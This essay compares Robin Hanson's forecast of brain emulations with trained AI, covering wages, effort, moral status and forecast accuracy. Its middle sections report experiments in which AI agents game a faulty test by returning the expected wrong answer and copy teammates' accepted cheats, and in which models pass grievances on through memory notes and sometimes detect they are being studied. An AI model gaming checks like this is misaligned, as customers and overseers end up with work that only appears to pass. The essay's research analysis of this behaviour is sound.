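Much of Hanson's analysis of copying also applies to trained AI. A company trains a system once and runs as many copies as customers will pay for. People now routinely use AI as something like Hanson's spurs, which are em copies made for a short task and then ended or retired. A customer starts a session, gets the work and closes it, and nobody has to provide for the copy's retirement.

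His picture of firms changes more. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), the economist Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. This is a thought experiment, and he says many former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it.

If Furman is right, each remaining person does what three and a half people used to do. AI takes over much of the junior work while some senior people stay. An em firm would probably cut its staff in a different order, because it would first scan the best senior economists, whose judgement is hardest to hire, and their copies could do the junior work too. Junior economists become senior ones by doing junior work, so an AI firm that stopped hiring beginners might run short of advisers within a few decades, unless AI learned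 to do the advisers' jobs as well. Hanson's ems wouldn't have this problem, because a firm could keep using one experienced adviser for centuries of subjective time.

AI can also perform unevenly where an em would be reliable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real café and a shop in which AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It treats the gap between clean, well-defined tasks and messy real ones as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AI. An em scanned from a café manager would already know what to do when the milk doesn't arrive. A growth model should represent this difference in the share of tasks that machines can do, which is still rising for AI.

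The number of distinct minds matters more for AI than for ems. Suppose one checker misses 10% of the errors in a contract. Two checkers with unrelated weaknesses would together miss only 1%, but two copies that always overlook the same things would still miss 10%. With a thousand clans, an em law firm could easily find a second checker who thinks differently, while an AI firm has fewer minds to choose from. But copies in different roles may not share every weakness. In one of the cheating experiments described below, a copy of the model that had cheated reviewed the work and approved only one of 172 cheats.

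### Does pay make AI work harder?

To test whether language models respond to money, Belotti and colleagues told them in some trials that they would earn $0.50 for each correct answer, and in others that there was no pay. Accuracy was 68.6% with the promise of pay and 68.1% without it. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either. Each accuracy figure comes from 3,680 attempts, so a large effect would have shown up.

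Belotti and colleagues conclude that a language model always makes as much effort as its design allows, but their experiment can't quite show this. The models had nothing to spend the money they were offered on, and the researchers had already set the effort level to "high" wherever it was adjustable. Each attempt was also a fresh session with no memory of the last, so the flat accuracy over repeated attempts doesn't show that the models never tire. An em loaded from a rested backup for each sum wouldn't tire either.

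There is evidence that models can do less than their best. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The models gave consistent ratings when asked again, rating coding tasks high and counting to a billion low. Higher ratings went with better work, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41, although another language model graded the work.

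Adding a promise of $1,000 to the instructions made models more likely to choose a task, but didn't reliably improve how they did it. Adding a sentence that called the task meaningless or futile made the answers shorter and worse. The result for futility is less surprising than it sounds, because that sentence also said there was "no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions might take as an instruction.

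If these results held for newer models, an economist would have to treat an AI's choice of job separately from its work in that job, because pay would affect the choice but have little effect on the work. For a human or an em, pay can affect both.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested language models' choices in a setting closer to a market. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. One of them, Sonnet 4, brought up consciousness about 80 times in 100 answers. Each model could then move between four virtual rooms containing letters to answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite subjects, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive chores and insults. In some sessions the model had 200 coins to spend, and the favourite room cost 20 to enter while the room of insults cost two. In others, entering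 the room of insults earned 20 coins and entering the favourite room earned two.

Across the 90 sessions, models' stated preferences generally matched their behavior, though more closely in some models than in others. Tagliabue and Dung aren't sure that this measures anything like wellbeing. An AI that would give up coins to avoid unpleasant work could have something like a reservation wage. But employers don't have to offer that choice, and a provider could train the preference away.

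Pay affects AI work when it goes to whoever controls the computing. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that an AI agent maximises the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, and acknowledges that this partly confuses the agent with its provider. The assumption makes sense for the provider, because a company that charges a flat fee has a reason to use a low effort setting, while one paid by results has a reason to use a higher one.

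*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) works out how much effort a firm would buy. It assumes that accuracy q rises with the number of tokens x, the pieces of text that a model processes, according to

q(x) = M (1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. Suppose a correct answer is worth a dollar to the customer, the firm running the model gets a fraction α of that, and tokens cost c each. The firm adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

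x* = (1/k) ln(αkM / c)

If α is below c/(kM), the firm doesn't run the model at all.

With M = 0.9, k = 0.5 per thousand tokens and a price of 1.5 cents per thousand, a firm that gets 40 cents for a correct answer buys about 5,000 tokens and reaches 82.5% accuracy. Doubling the payment to 80 cents raises accuracy to only about 86%. A modeller could use much the same equation for an em that thinks about a problem for longer. But an em might decide for itself how long to think, so its employer would have to give it a reason to keep thinking.

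### Hard work and complaints

Pay also mattered little in an experiment on working conditions by Alex Imas, Jeremy Nguyen and Andy Hall, described in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* They ran 3,680 sessions with three leading models, each of which had to summarise a technical document as one of four workers on a team. Half got quick approval and clear feedback. The rest had to revise adequate work five or six times, and were told only that it still didn't meet the requirements. The researchers also varied how the team divided its pay, how polite the manager was, and whether the model was threatened with shutdown and replacement.

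Afterward the models answered a survey of political attitudes. Those given the repetitive work were more likely to question the system's legitimacy and agreed more that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was at most about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to labour unions and redistribution. Unequal pay and a rude manager had no large effect on any model.

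A firm can undo such a change by starting a new session, much as an em's owner could reload a backup. But firms often want an AI to keep what it has learned, so they let it write notes for later sessions. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, models that had done the repetitive work wrote notes about it, and models that read these notes in new sessions expressed more radical attitudes even when their own work was easy. One note included the advice to "remember the feeling of having no voice". A manager who wanted to keep the skills but remove the grievance would have to edit the notes, and might cut something useful.

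Free Systems reports only attitudes, and its researchers leave for later whether work was worse in the unhappy sessions. Until someone measures that, there is no reason to include AI grievances in a growth forecast. Some of the models also wrote text suggesting they had detected that they were in a study.

### AI as a substitute for human subjects

Nobody can experiment on ems, so a forecaster might ask a language model to act as one, as researchers already use models in place of human subjects. *Outraged AI* (2025) uses a game in which a player divides 30 points with somebody else. An observer with 10 points can then cut the divider's earnings to zero by giving up as many as nine of those points. A worker who cared only about its own pay would never do this. *Outraged AI* concludes that when language models enforce fairness, they put emotion ahead of the points they give up. But the instructions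 gave each model a human character to play, so the anger may have been part of the role.

An AI acting as a person can also miss what makes work hard. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) had AI agents fill in a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is, to predict what people would say. The agents predicted best when they had a human character and also went through the task. They noticed most of the changes the researchers had made to the tasks, but underestimated the work of handling email and using a website because they overlooked some of the burdens, which an em would feel as much as the scanned person would.

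### How cheating spreads between AI agents

The best evidence that AI workers influence each other comes from 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and instructed them not to write code just to pass a test and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

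When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted could start the cheating even without an example to copy. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty record and no such sentence.

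Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show agents a method that works. Changing only the label had a large effect, which supports the permission explanation. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But the 68% who still copied may have been using the record as a source of working code. In the experiment with an AI reviewer, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected.

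Vaid also looked inside a small open model for signs of permission to cheat. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, the model scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little to the experiments on labels.

Honest teammates could reduce cheating if they spoke up early. When nobody had labelled the cheat, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. When the cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

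Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% otherwise. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating doesn't always spread.

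These results would change an economic model's equations as well as its numbers. Suppose agents in a team start out cheating as rarely as lone agents do, and every cheat appears in the record as accepted. In a team of four, the chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.93^4, or about 25%. In a team of 16 it is 69%. Using Vaid's rates of 94% and 4%, about 27% of agents in the smaller teams would cheat in the next round, and 66% in the larger ones. Output per worker then depends on the size of the team and on what its members have seen, so multiplying the number of workers by an average no longer works. (Most real work doesn't come with a faulty test, so these rates are far too high for an ordinary firm.)

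Hanson expected copies of one person to trust each other and to share blind spots. Vaid's agents were not brain emulations, but most were copies of a single model, and bad habits spread quickly among them. It is much less clear whether their behaviour could grow into anything like a religion. Tagliabue and Dung mention a "spiritual bliss attractor state", a kind of conversation that Anthropic has found its Claude models drifting into. An AI gives up nothing by talking this way, whereas the faith Hanson expects of ems would take up their time and affect whom they married.

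### Does it matter if AI only imitates people?

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many complaints about bad jobs. A model that turns against its manager after six pointless revisions may be continuing a familiar story. Imas, Nguyen and Hall accept that their agents are in a sense playing a role, but answer that this could still affect decisions if the agents were judging insurance claims or job applications.

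For a forecast of output, this answer is good enough. A customer who receives software that only appears to work is just as badly off if the AI that wrote it was imitating a dishonest programmer. Imitation is a bigger problem for anyone applying an experiment's results to the next model, because a small change in training might remove the behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues, whose study Vaid cites, found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

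An economist studying ems could start with what we know about how people respond to wages, bosses and colleagues, and adjust it for who gets copied. With trained AI, they would have to measure these responses again whenever a company released a new version. The four versions of GPT-5 that Belotti and colleagues tested came out within seven months.

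## How much moral and social detail should the forecast contain?

Because an em would behave like a particular person, a forecaster can say far more about ems than about the next version of a trained AI. Hanson goes into so much detail that *The Age of Em* spends two pages on the swear words ems might use, according to Alexander's *Book Review*. Hanson told Fitch that people swear today, and that practices will probably continue even if we don't fully understand where they come from. But swearing has no effect on growth or wages, and each such detail is one more thing that could be wrong.

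### How often are detailed forecasts right?

Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall, allowing for the chance that they don't. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, these figures would imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold.

That looks too high now. Hanson expected ems to come first partly because AI researchers he asked informally thought their fields had gone only 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. At that pace, the rest would take centuries. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within fifty years. The surveys were much closer than Hanson's informal sample. If the chance that ems come first is now one in twenty, the em scenario accounts for only 1.5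 of Hanson's 10 percentage points. The rest would have to come from the parts of his analysis that also apply to other AI, such as how copying affects wages.

Hanson defends detailed forecasting by pointing to its record. He cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that a later study scored as 80% correct on computers and communications and 50% correct on other technology. He also cites a set of a thousand technology forecasts that beat chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. Alexander answers that these forecasts looked only a few decades ahead, that they were mostly simple estimates, such as population size, and that none described a whole society.

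Alexander finds only one forecast comparable in scope, a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Alexander counted 28 predictions and judged eight at least somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted telephone calls to anywhere in the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples and the eradication of all animals and insects.

Eight in 28 is 29%, close to Hanson's 30%. But Watkins's predictions didn't depend on any one technology arriving, so it is fairer to compare them with Hanson's 10%, and an analysis can be useful without being right. Hanson's stated confidence is therefore modest. Alexander agrees that Hanson isn't explicitly overconfident, but finds it odd that he goes into so much detail.

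Alexander's more serious worry is about Hanson's method, which often assumes that competition will push ems toward efficient institutions. These include prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. By Alexander's account, Hanson invented prediction markets and has promoted them for decades. Watkins similarly thought English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient, but English kept them because nobody gains by changing their spelling alone. A firm can adopt a prediction market on its own, so that forecast is safer than Watkins's. Hanson's forecasts about how whole cities will vote or allocate land are weaker because they also require many people to change together.

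### Twenty details at 80% each

Suppose a forecast contains twenty independent details, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

0.8^20 ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. People easily miss this, because a detailed story feels more believable than a bare claim. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people gave a higher probability to an invasion followed by a break in diplomatic relations than others gave to the break alone. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* draws on their work and invites readers to count how many details their favourite futurist adds.

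Multiplying the probabilities of the details shows that a whole scenario is very unlikely to come true. Hanson doesn't expect it to, and he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. His claim is about the share of details that hold, which the argument doesn't address. On average, 16 of the twenty details would be true, and the chance that at least ten are true is over 99.9%.

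That last figure depends on the details being independent, and many of Hanson's aren't. Suppose ten of the twenty follow from one premise, such as that ems keep ordinary human personalities, and the premise has an 80% chance of being true. Those ten details are then either all true or all false. The expected score is still 16, and the chance of a perfect forecast rises to about 9%, but there is a one in five chance that at least half the forecast is wrong. The page audit, in which half of Caplan's disputes depended on docility, suggests that Hanson's book is closer to this second case.

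Details that build on other details need more caution. If a forecast about em weddings is 80% likely given three earlier conclusions, and each of those is also 80% likely, the forecast has about a 41% chance of being right. A forecaster who has worked on a scenario for years can easily forget that the earlier conclusions are uncertain too.

In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asks critics to score all of his hundreds of forecasts and take the average, since anybody could find a few mistakes among so many. He also wants credit for how many forecasts he can make with reasonable accuracy. This is fair to the author but not much help to a reader with a particular question. If a book made 90 correct forecasts about social life and 10 wrong ones about wages and ownership, it would score 90%, but an investor who relied on the wrong ones could lose everything.

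### Detail as a check on consistency

The best argument for including detail is that it exposes contradictions. Hanson collects his conclusions into a single scenario and tries to make them fit together. He compares this to the work of economic historians, who often describe a whole place and time and speculate where they lack data.

Distance is a good example. Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres, because over longer distances they would notice the signal delay. At ten thousand times human speed, the limit is about 1.5 kilometres. A forecast in which managers run that fast and hold frequent meetings across a large city contradicts itself, but a forecaster would miss this without asking where the managers' hardware is. The plumber's retirement promise is another detail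 that matters more than it seems to, because the hardware it requires cuts output by 87%.

Consistency can't show that a scenario is true, because conclusions that follow from the same false premise will agree with each other. Hanson guards against this by keeping to textbook results once he has assumed cheap ems. He told Fitch he worries about becoming an eccentric who makes too many personal judgements and loses touch with reality.

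Detail also helps people decide whether they would want the future being forecast. A world whose economy grows 45% a year could be wonderful or dreadful. Hanson, quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, tells readers who study the details and still want to disown their descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

### Does Hanson assume that ems are people?

Part of Caplan's objection is to the word "descendants." On Bet On It, he argues that Hanson claims to set aside the philosophy of mind but bases the whole book on the assumption that ems are as human as anyone else. As evidence, he points to how little Hanson writes about biological humans, whom Caplan and most other people would regard as their descendants. He suggests that a neutral author would have divided the book evenly between humans and ems.

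Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said he was applying the human sciences to ems, and that replacing "people" with a disclaimer every time would have made the book unreadable. He also said that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them equal emphasis would have made the book very short.

In his rejoinder to Hanson, Caplan calls this explanation bizarre because humans in Hanson's own scenario become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He wants to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to their politics and religion.

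Hanson is right about language, because most of his forecasts depend only on how ems behave. An em that drafts contracts lowers lawyers' wages whether or not it feels anything. But Caplan is right about emphasis, at least for a book that claims to be neutral. Suppose a trillion ems run at a thousand times human speed alongside eight billion humans. If ems are conscious, humans have less than a thousandth of 1% of all the experience in that world, and even a short chapter on humans gives them more than their share. If ems aren't conscious, humans have all of it except what animals feel. Hanson could have avoided the question by basing each group's space on how much there is to forecast about it, but the effects of sudden wealth on eight billion people would surely have filled more than a few pages.

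Hanson also stops being neutral when he discusses how good ems' lives would be. A profile by the Future of Life Institute reports that he expects ems to think and feel just as we would. In the book, he writes that it is "worth remembering" that nearly all humans and animals have lived near subsistence. Caplan complained that such attempts to calm readers backfire. Hanson replied that calling a fact worth remembering isn't the same as telling anyone not to worry. Caplan took this as a retreat and accused Hanson of promoting the em era until someone challenges his arguments, then claiming only to describe it.

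### Would ems feel anything?

In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan argues that we can't tell whether a machine has feelings from the fact that it acts as though it does. He starts from the problem of other minds, which is that each of us observes only our own feelings and has to infer everyone else's. He considers behaviour a poor guide because many things that express thoughts don't have any. *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than most people do, while a mouse expresses very little, yet almost everyone thinks the mouse is conscious and the book isn't. Similarly, a chess program responds to its opponent, but nobody wonders whether it starts to feel when the difficulty is turned up.

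Several readers replied that a book doesn't closely imitate a conscious being, since it can't answer a question. One of them, Tom Davies, asked at what point a person would stop being conscious if engineers replaced the brain with an emulation, one neuron at a time. Another reader, Matt Skene, supported Caplan with a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of China press buttons to reproduce the signals in a brain. Block found it strange to think that this would create a mind.

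Caplan's examples work better against chatbots than against ems. A diary or a language model can produce a person's words by a process very different from the one in that person's head. An em, by definition, produces the same behaviour as the person from the same internal causes, so the inference from our own case is much stronger.

In *A Philosophical Bet*, Caplan argues that if we took neurology seriously, we would learn that feelings require a biological brain. Someone could put out a fire by pouring a real brain over it, but not by using a computer simulation of that brain, and he sees no more reason to expect the simulation to feel.

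Caplan's comparison to fire assumes what it needs to prove. A simulated fire doesn't burn anything, but a simulated calculator really does add, so Caplan has to show that feeling is more like burning than like adding. Hanson responds in *Beware Concept Intuitions* that our built-in concepts evolved because they were useful to our ancestors, so we have little reason to think they match the basic categories of the universe. That is a good reason to distrust Caplan's confidence, but it applies equally to anyone who finds it obvious that an em would feel pain.

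People who accept the same forecast can judge it in opposite ways if they disagree about whether ems are conscious. Caplan predicts that ems will be enslaved and humans will be rich and safe. He calls this a great outcome because he thinks ems would feel no more pain than paper does in a shredder. Someone who accepted his whole prediction but thought ems were conscious might call the same outcome the largest system of slavery in history.

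Caplan's verdict also requires him to be extremely sure that ems are not conscious. A trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed would together live 125,000 years for every year of human life. If there is a 1% chance that ems are conscious, the expected amount of conscious slavery is 1,250 years for each year of human life. The chance would have to be one in 125,000 to bring this down to one year. Not everybody thinks we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous populations, and contented slaves might have lives worth living, but uncertainty about consciousness is no reason to leave ems out of the calculation.

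### Hanson's ratings and Alexander's values

On Econlib, Caplan (2016) asked Hanson to rate three worlds from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the em era as the book describes it, and an em era where humans go extinct within a year. Hanson changed the first to a world where humans never develop any AI and eventually die out naturally. He rated the worlds 2, 5 and 4.9, respectively.

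Caplan (2016) was appalled and wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied in the comments that 0.1 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. That is true, but on his scale human extinction cancels only a thirtieth of the world's gain from reaching the em era. Anyone who shared his ratings would choose ems without humans over humans without AI. Hanson repeated that he claims expertise on facts, not values, and no growth or wage forecast in his book depends on these ratings.

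Hanson views the em era favourably largely because a great many creatures would find their lives worth living. He expects them to be fairly happy, because productive people tend to be. Alexander concedes that a world whose inhabitants are happy to work eighteen hours a day is hard to argue with on utilitarian grounds, but he objects that we value more than happiness and security. The society in *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment, yet readers recognise it as a dystopia. Alexander admits that his own values are arbitrary products of his time, but he wants to defend them anyway.

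Hanson thinks Alexander values people only for their leisure. He points out that most of the people we admire are workaholics, again using Alexander as an example. This is a good defence of ems who resemble Alexander, but it doesn't cover the ems Alexander fears most, whose employers have edited out everything except the current task, a step towards what he calls the Ascended Economy.

Editing also undermines the count of lives worth living. If an employer chose or adjusted an em until it said it loved its work, that statement tells us little about whether its life is good. On the podcast Conspicuous Cognition, the two hosts discuss a version of this called the House Elf Problem, and disagree about whether it would be fine or monstrous to design an AI that truly loved being our servant. We therefore need to know how employers got such cheerful workers in order to evaluate the em world, but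 not to forecast its output.

### What would humans owe to ems?

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what happens if digital minds have stronger claims to resources than humans do. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might qualify because they are cheap to run, experience more subjective time in a calendar year, or have been engineered to have wishes that are very easy to satisfy or pleasures that are more intense.

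A simple utilitarian would then have to give digital minds everything and let humanity perish. Less extreme principles also cause problems. If every mind received the same basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live. If every mind had a vote, digital minds could soon outvote humans on taxes and property.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. They suggest that an ordinary human might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they never explain the 90% figure.

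If an em economy doubled every month for twenty months, output would grow about a millionfold, and 0.01% of it would give each human a hundred times today's average income. The faster extra money loses its value to people, the better this compromise looks to them. In the earlier formula for saving, *a* measured how quickly that happens. Humans would get only about a third of the benefit of having all the output if *a* is 1, Hanson's figure, but about 99% if *a* is 2.

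The forum post also objects that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits because they need more, and a government could pay humans more than digital minds for the same reason. This policy works while the number of claimants is stable, but once anyone can create more claimants, even small payments exhaust the budget. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on copying. They think we would accept such limits for humans who could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

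The other objection concerns a principle that Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their brains are made of. Caplan could accept this principle because, as the post points out, somebody who thinks that only biological neurons can produce experience could accept it and still deny ems any rights.

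Shulman and Bostrom note that we might owe different things to digital minds that are very unlike ours, but that this reasoning doesn't apply to ems. They also consider designing minds that would willingly protect human property, and defend this partly on the grounds that a programmer building a new mind has no default to follow and must choose some set of preferences. But an em starts with the values of the person whose brain was scanned, so making it more generous to humans would mean overriding wishes it already had.

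More recent work treats most of these questions as open. The research agenda *Digital Minds* leaves open whether AI designs that produce consciousness would have any commercial value, but warns of a population explosion if they did. This uncertainty matters less for ems, because any consciousness they had would come with the skills employers wanted. Cody Fenwick, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the moral status of digital minds as a neglected problem. The organisation ranks it among the most important emerging problems, although potential solutions are still underdeveloped.

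### Moral beliefs as causes

Moral beliefs also affect what happens, so they belong in the forecast. To predict whether courts will let ems quit their jobs, an economist needs to know whether judges and voters will think of ems as people. The prediction doesn't depend on whether those beliefs are right. Caplan could be correct that ems feel nothing and still be wrong in his prediction about slavery, if enough people came to believe that they have feelings.

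Hanson and Caplan partly agree about how biological humans would see ems. Hanson thinks humans probably wouldn't see ems as basically the same as themselves, because people identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants. He adds that this matters mainly early in the transition, while human opinion still has a lot of influence. Hanson and Caplan disagree about how much these attitudes would affect the outcome. In Hanson's summary of the debate, Caplan and Alexander both expect competition to turn into a kind of hell unless strong moral feelings prevent it, whereas Hanson expects efficiency to keep most ems free.

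Surveys might not reveal which beliefs people will act on. Caplan argues that people might tell a pollster that ems are as human as anyone and still not act on it, just as most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. He offered to bet that no country with more than ten million people will grant any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States won't extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. These bets are useful because laws are easier to observe than consciousness. But they cover any kind of AI, so they might be settled before ems exist, and a country that refused a chatbot the right to quit might still grant it to an em copied from a living citizen's mother.

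Moral beliefs can also depend on which human features employers choose. If firms copied only placid people with few outside interests, the public would more easily see ems as equipment. A clan of charming, articulate ems might do more than any philosophical argument to advance the legal rights of all ems.

A forecast of income can include the belief as a probability. If wages settle at 1.2 times hardware cost, free ems keep a sixth of what they earn and owned ems keep nothing. A forecaster who saw a 30% chance that the law would free them could report an average of 5%, but it would be better to report both cases with their odds, because ems wouldn't keep 5% in either case.
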